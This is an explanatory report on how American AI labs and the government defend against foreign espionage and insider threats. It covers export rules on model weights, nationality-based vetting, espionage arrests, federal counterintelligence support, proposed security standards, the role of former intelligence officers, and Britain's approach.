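Export law can require an employer to consider an employee's citizenship. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the company would need a licence to send the technology there, it also needs one to show it to the employee. The rules use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, regardless of where they were born, and they exempt green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum. When a company applies for an H-1B visa for someone, it must state whether the person's work will require such a licence.

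The Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

No replacement appears to have taken effect, so a lab doesn't seem to need an export licence to let a Chinese engineer in San Francisco work with its weights. It might need one to show the same engineer unpublished designs for advanced chips. Published research and models that anyone can download generally fall outside the controls.

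A company can break discrimination law by being too careful about export law. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. Lawyers usually advise companies to keep these checks separate from verifying that employees are allowed to work, and to ask about export status only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

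### Reactions since October 2026

Alfozan's arrest on a charge of bugging OpenAI's offices led to a public argument about foreign staff. The Department of Justice began the headline of its announcement with "Saudi National". According to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), Alfozan had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than ten years. Because he was a permanent resident, a ban on temporary visa holders wouldn't have applied to him.

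Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire used the arrest to renew their argument that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". OpenAI employees discussed on an internal messaging system whether the Trump administration would now press the company not to hire foreign nationals, according to one of two employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post.

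OpenAI had taken the opposite side in April, when Mulligan called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" at an event on Capitol Hill and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly announced any restriction by nationality since the arrest. Anthropic has its own reason to be nervous, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers in March that the company's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind its dispute with the Defense Department.

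The most visible reaction in Congress has concerned the chipmaker Nvidia. In November, the Republican leaders of three House committees asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to explain his dealings with a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials call a spy, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Scribner (2026) reported in *What we know about the mystery woman* that her company also faces questions about China's access to advanced AI chips.

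Some newspapers made puns on the name Huang. On 11 November, the Asian American Journalists Association objected that headlines were turning Asian surnames into punchlines (Qin, 2026, *AAJA calls for responsible language in coverage of China and national security*). The association called reporting on alleged espionage legitimate and important, but warned against "casting entire communities under suspicion". Its complaint was about the press, not the labs. Lawyers and activists had already raised concerns about investigations in June, when they told Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, that the Trump administration had increased its targeting of Chinese scientists.

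### Congress and the national laboratories

The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which Senators Cotton, Lee and others introduced in March 2025, is an example of what a nationality rule might look like. It would restrict access to the Energy Department's national laboratories for nationals of countries that the United States regards as adversaries.

In their June letter, Cotton and Lee cited department figures for fiscal year 2025: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures measure foreigners' access rather than the loss of secrets, and one scientist may account for several visits. The senators also asked what counterintelligence assessments the department had made where Chinese researchers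 were concentrated. The answer would be much better evidence than the totals.

A nationality rule is easier to apply at the national laboratories than at AI companies. The government owns most of the laboratories, some of them design nuclear weapons, and Congress can decide who enters. A frontier AI company would need a statute or executive order before it could safely exclude people by nationality. It also competes for staff with companies in London, Toronto and Beijing. If Congress kept Chinese nationals out of American frontier AI companies, many of those researchers would probably do the same work for a competitor, some of them in China.

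### Looking at access and pressure instead

A lab can deal with most of the danger by basing its checks on what a person could take, without a list of countries. Under the proposal in Just Security to match checks to possible harm, an American with access to raw weights would face a tougher investigation than a Chinese citizen who works on the company's website. This approach would also have caught Ames and Hanssen, who were both American, sooner than any rule about foreigners.

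Technical limits on copying model weights also protect employees. If no one can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, a foreign service gains much less by threatening one engineer's family, and the engineer can truthfully say that they can't comply. For this to work, the lab has to make the limits widely known, because a foreign service that doesn't know about them may still make the threat, which does harm even if it can't succeed.

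To deal with pressure on employees, a lab needs to hear about threats early. It could promise in writing that no one will lose their job just for reporting a threat, and name someone outside the employee's management chain to receive reports. It might temporarily move the employee to less sensitive work at full pay. Paying for a lawyer, or for relatives to move, would make the promise more believable. Some threats will involve crimes that the company should report to the FBI, and employees should know that before they come forward.

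Visas are a source of pressure that the lab controls. An H-1B worker who loses a job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A lab could start green-card applications early and pay for them. Faster citizenship, as Mulligan proposed, would help more, but it would not protect parents who remain within reach of another government.

Travel rules can also apply to everyone. A lab could give any employee who goes abroad a temporary laptop with no access to sensitive systems, whatever the destination. Briefings can reasonably differ by country because some destinations are more dangerous than others. An American going to a conference in Shanghai needs that briefing at least as much as a colleague who grew up there.

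None of this guarantees fair treatment, because investigators still decide which alerts to pursue. A lab can test whether they decide fairly by removing names, birthplaces and languages from a sample of its old alerts and asking investigators which ones they would pursue. If they would not pursue some alerts that had led them to question people, and most of those people were Chinese, the lab would know that its investigators were reacting to origin. It could then retrain them, or hide names, birthplaces and languages until the first review is over.

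## Who should defend AI companies against foreign intelligence services?

Even careful vetting of a lab's employees may not reveal that a stranger is watching their homes. In November 2026 federal prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over an alleged scheme to gather information about employees of Palantir, which is also a defence company. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him. He allegedly stalked employees at home, followed one woman for nearly 30 miles and tried to photograph laptop screens in coffee shops. After a report to the police, he changed his car and phone number. The FBI recovered a notebook with ten employees' addresses and notes on their strengths and weaknesses.

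A company can teach its staff to notice when they are being followed, but it can't search or arrest the person following them. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in written answers (2022) that companies should protect their valuable assets because they know best what those are, but that only the government can identify and disrupt foreign intelligence operations. Few people dispute this division in principle, but there is disagreement about how well the government does its part and what it may ask of companies in return.

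### What the US government offers

| Body | Main help | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Briefings; criminal and counterintelligence investigations | Any company |
| DCSA, the main clearance agency | Vetting, inspections, advice on suspicious foreign contacts | Companies with classified contracts |
| Military investigators, such as the Air Force Office of Special Investigations | Threat briefings and investigations | Mainly companies that do defence work |
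| NSA | Technical advice and intelligence about hackers | Mainly defence contractors, and now some AI labs |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Published guidance | Anyone |

Most AI labs get much less help from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) than a traditional weapons maker does, because that help is tied to classified work. DCSA oversees around 10,000 companies, according to *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* (Vergun, 2025), but a lab with one classified project gets DCSA's attention mainly for that project.

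General advice is easy to find. ODNI's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024) gives young technology companies examples of how a foreign state might target them. According to Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division warns in a video that recruiters now work mostly online.

The FBI also gives "defensive briefings", in which agents tell someone that a foreign service may be interested in them. In *Billionaires Need Defensive Briefings Too* (2026), Longman recalls that his uncle, an engineering professor at Columbia University, got one after a trip to Asia. The professor was unnerved to learn that the government had been monitoring his movements.

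A warning about a named person helps a company far more than general advice. Twitter got one about Ali Alzabarah, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang apparently got none about the woman officials suspected of spying. A counterintelligence scholar asked why in *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn't Stop Jensen* (The Conversation, 2026). Since 2015, American intelligence agencies have had a formal duty to warn people of threats to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them. That duty doesn't cover recruitment or theft, so officials can choose whether to warn a lab about a suspected spy.

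### Why agencies hold back

Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Space companies have similarly complained that government intelligence about hackers is often too highly classified and hard to act on, GovExec reported.

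Agencies have several good reasons not to warn a lab. Suppose the CIA has a source inside a foreign service who reveals that an engineer at a lab is working for it. If the lab cuts off the engineer's access the next morning, the foreign service may work out who talked. Officials can remove details that point to the source and pass on the rest, but what remains may be too vague to use. For example, a lab told only that someone on its chip team may have been approached would have a hundred suspects and no evidence against any of them.

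The FBI may also want a suspect to stay in the job while agents identify the handler. The suspect may be innocent, as Brian Kelley was, the CIA officer whom investigators suspected of Robert Hanssen's spying. Kelley worked for an agency with procedures for such cases, but a private employee could lose a job over a warning they never see.

A less defensible reason is a shortage of investigators, since an agency with too few will tend to take companies' reports and rarely call back. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the House Intelligence Committee that counterterrorism work after the September 11 attacks had drawn resources away from tracking China's spies, as DiMolfetta reported in July. The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that more recent shifts in FBI and Homeland Security priorities have weakened American counterintelligence further.

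Outsiders can't easily check the executives' complaint because neither the government nor the companies publish what they share with each other. Companies also withhold information from the government, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum. The government could publish how many warnings it gave AI companies each year and how long it took to answer their reports, without naming anyone.

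### What Washington promised in 2026

On 2 June 2026 an executive order made it federal policy to protect American technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump's memorandum three days later listed help with vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, research that companies can't undertake alone, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum says only that partnerships with "willing" companies "may" include these things.

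Executive orders have told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect American quantum research from foreign spies, but AI had no equivalent framework in July, according to DiMolfetta.

On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement, as Lotz quotes it, doesn't name any labs or describe any particular service.

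In the same statement, the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology. Earlier that week, there had been reports that it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had. It could have good reason to ask, since it has warned that labs' discoveries threaten cryptographic systems. But a lab that gives the NSA access so it can help against spies may also be showing its research to an agency that wants to restrict some of it.

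The White House announcements of 29 September 2026 do not address spying. The executive order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that day on how models behave. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

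Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the terms concerns foreign intelligence services, staff vetting or the theft of weights. A company could ask its auditor and board committee to examine insider risk too, but the accord creates no legal requirement, and a company can sign it without changing its security.

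### Better company programmes and more intelligence

In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr, 2026), the law professors Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr call on Congress to find out whether other important companies are as oblivious to espionage as Nvidia seems to have been, and to push the executive branch and companies to improve their defences. The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* also calls for an alliance of government, industry and universities.

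The best argument for such an alliance is that each side often holds evidence the other lacks. A lab may know that an engineer has a new consulting client, while the FBI knows that the client is a front for a foreign service. Neither fact alone would lead to an investigation. The Cipher Brief describes a researcher at a large company who resigned to help her family in China. The company's monitoring then revealed that she had been sending information to Chinese government agents. The Cipher Brief doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story, but a private employer is unlikely to have identified her contacts as government agents without official help.

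Cooperation still depends on companies choosing to act, and some evidence suggests that they don't. *The name is Spy, Corporate Spy* (Klement, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli on American companies that lost secrets to spies. The companies' revenue fell by an average of 40 per cent within five years, yet they barely changed whom they hired or worked with. The fall is so large that other causes may explain part of it, since spies probably prefer industries in which foreign rivals are already growing. A company that keeps hiring foreign researchers after a theft may also have decided that it needs them. AI labs do respond to the threat. Anthropic's counterintelligence hires, for example, more than doubled in 2026, according to Ma.

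### Binding standards

Andersen told the House Judiciary Committee that the country should treat AI companies as critical infrastructure, a category that includes power stations and banks. The economic argument for compulsory standards is that a lab pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. A lab that spends heavily on security may also fall behind a rival that doesn't, but a rule would slow both.

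Nuclear power stations show how such a rule could apply to people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators, many of them private companies, to investigate anyone who will enter protected areas unescorted. Most of these workers need no security clearance, but the operators check their identity, job history, credit and reputation, get their criminal records from the FBI, and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors watch for worrying behaviour afterwards. Someone refused access can learn the reasons and ask for a review.

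A similar law for people who handle model weights would give labs access to better records and candidates a right of appeal, which private vetting lacks. It would be less useful for protecting training methods, because far more people need to know them to do their jobs.

Opponents can fairly say that labs change too fast for detailed rules. A lab may rebuild its systems several times a year, while a reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment. RAND's experts couldn't agree on which measures would stop a capable state. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by testing whether a lab's security works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on power stations at least once every three years, and an AI regulator could pay skilled insiders to try to steal a decoy file.

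### Clearances for a few people

A narrower proposal would give clearances to a handful of people at each lab, such as the head of security and the chief insider-risk investigator, so that officials could share classified warnings with them. The Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored similar clearances for selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even companies with no classified contract.

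A classified warning can be hard to use. A cleared investigator may learn that an engineer has met a foreign intelligence officer but be unable to tell the chief executive or the personnel department, let alone the engineer. The investigator could watch the engineer's account more closely or look for unclassified evidence of the same facts. Dismissing the engineer for a reason that nobody is allowed to state would be unfair and might lead to a lawsuit.

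Clearances also give the government power over a company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned within days. A lab that relied on a few cleared people for its warnings could lose all of those warnings if the government suspended their clearances.

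### Treating labs like defence contractors

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says AI companies handle technology important to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. The companies might not want that oversight, according to Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026).

A contractor with classified work must appoint a security officer and a senior official responsible for insider threats. It must report suspicious foreign contacts and any damaging information about its cleared staff. It must also disclose foreign ownership and admit inspectors. If these duties applied to AI companies, the government would know much more about attempts to recruit AI researchers.

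Applying all the rules to a whole lab would do more harm than good, mainly because clearances are for citizens. The rules don't guarantee safety either. US officials have several times concluded that China stole data on military aircraft, DiMolfetta noted, and Edward Snowden worked for a contractor. The duty to report suspicious contacts would be the most useful rule to borrow, because it requires no clearance and gives the FBI a chance to link approaches made to different labs.

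All these measures concern the target of the theft. Lyons, the former CIA officer who wants federal authority for company vetting, complained to senators that prosecuting one thief after another leaves the foreign system behind them "untouched". Van Cleave likewise wanted the government to do much more to disrupt foreign operations, which even excellent company security would not do.

### What former officials may do for a lab

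The law limits what intelligence veterans can bring to an AI company, because their duty to keep government secrets lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

Suppose a former FBI agent at a lab recognises an applicant's name from an old classified file. The agent can't tell the hiring manager what was in the file, but can inform the FBI about the application and make sure the lab runs its usual checks properly. The agent can also freely use general knowledge, such as how an intelligence recruiter builds trust or which questions expose a false identity.

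Other laws restrict lobbying. Former federal employees may never represent an employer before the government in a specific case that they worked on personally, such as an investigation. Senior officials must generally also wait a year before trying to influence their old agency for someone else. Retired generals of Paul Nakasone's rank may not lobby the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for two years. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board four months after retiring, so the ban covered most of his first two years there. These rules don't stop a former official from reporting a crime or receiving a warning.

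The main legitimate benefit of old contacts is speed. A former agent knows which FBI office handles a certain kind of case and what evidence it needs. A current agent who trusts the caller may open a file that afternoon instead of the following month.

On the same phone call, a serving officer might let slip something classified, or the veteran might pass on a colleague's private messages as a favour. Neither exchange would leave a record that a judge, a company lawyer or the person concerned could examine. Federal law bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. The law probably covers chatbot conversations, so passing on a customer's chats as a favour could be illegal.

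Former intelligence and FBI officers are also targets. Foreign services have had some success using fake jobs and consulting offers to get secrets from former American officials, according to GovExec. A service that recruited a lab's investigator would gain government secrets and learn how the lab detects threats.

### Whom do they work for?

Some staff may fear that former officers will act for their old agencies. Such officers may have lifelong friends at those agencies, share their worldview and hope to return to government. At Twitter, suspicion fell on James Baker, a former FBI general counsel who had become one of the company's senior lawyers. Elon Musk dismissed him in December 2022, citing concern about Baker's possible role in suppressing information. Baker's old job made it easy to believe that he had acted for the FBI, though nobody proved it.

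The usual reply, that former officers owe the company the same duties as any other employee, assumes that the company and the government usually want the same thing. It is still a reasonable presumption about individuals. A former agent who has spent years working under warrants may be more careful about a search than a manager who has never needed one, and there is no public evidence that any lab's recruits have secretly worked for an agency while employed there.

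The Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported. A Pentagon official had cited Anthropic's staff with ties to China as one of the department's concerns. A lab that tells officials about its employees' foreign ties must therefore consider that the government could use the information against it in court.

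The June memorandum creates a related problem by telling agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights this provision for clients. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and the White House lists sharing threat intelligence as one possible reason. The two sides could therefore keep exchanging warnings during a dispute, but only if an agency head agrees. The government has its own reason to keep exchanging them, since it relies on AI that it "does not own", as Nguyen and Horowitz put it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

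Loyalty can also be a problem when a veteran is open about his views. David Cohen, the former CIA deputy director who advises Anthropic, published an essay in October questioning the American ban on spying on foreign companies to give US businesses an advantage. He wrote that the old reasons for the ban "no longer hold", according to a copy in ChinaTechNews' *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), and he discussed the essay on American public radio in *Why should the CIA should spy on companies abroad?* (Ermyas, Kelly and McNamee, 2026). Cohen's views are his own, and an adviser has no power over Anthropic. But if Washington adopted his views, American labs might receive stolen foreign research, and their customers abroad would have more reason to distrust them.

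A lab can reduce these risks without guessing anyone's loyalties. It can route every contact with an agency about an employee through a named lawyer, keep a record of each one, and have a director without an intelligence background read those records. It can also keep former officers out of disputes with the agencies they served.

### How Britain does it

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain faces much the same problem. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told people in advanced technology at a gathering in Silicon Valley that "geopolitics is interested in you, even if you're not interested in geopolitics", as Shedd (2026) reminded a House committee.

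Companies in Britain have a more obvious place to ask for help. The National Protective Security Authority publishes free advice on hiring, insider risk, investors and travel for all kinds of businesses, including those without defence contracts. It is part of MI5, the service that catches spies, so its advisers can draw on current cases.

MI5 also sometimes names people in public warnings. In January 2022 it told Parliament that a London lawyer, Christine Lee, had engaged in political interference for the Chinese Communist Party. In November 2025 it named two LinkedIn profiles that it said Chinese intelligence was using to recruit contacts. A warning like the second could be very useful to a lab, because staff could search their messages for the profiles. The first shows the risk to the person named. Lee denied the accusation and prosecutors did not charge her, but MI5 had already made the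 accusation public. She sued, and a tribunal found in 2024 that the warning was lawful.

British law may also be better suited than American law to cases in which foreign powers recruit researchers. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of taking or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors can win by proving that the defendant acted for a foreign power and ought reasonably to have known it. An engineer who accepted large payments from a mysterious consultancy without asking who was behind it would find it harder to plead ignorance than under the American espionage law.

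Britain ties clearances less closely to citizenship. Officials can clear foreign nationals, but normally look for about five years' British residence for regular access to secret material. Britain could therefore give classified warnings to a wider range of lab staff, though a company still needs an official sponsor.

Britain has not made insider-risk programmes or staff vetting compulsory for AI labs either, and it publishes no figures showing whether its companies lose fewer secrets. Its clearest advantage is that security chiefs know whom to call when they are worried, whereas American labs hire former FBI agents partly to get that knowledge.
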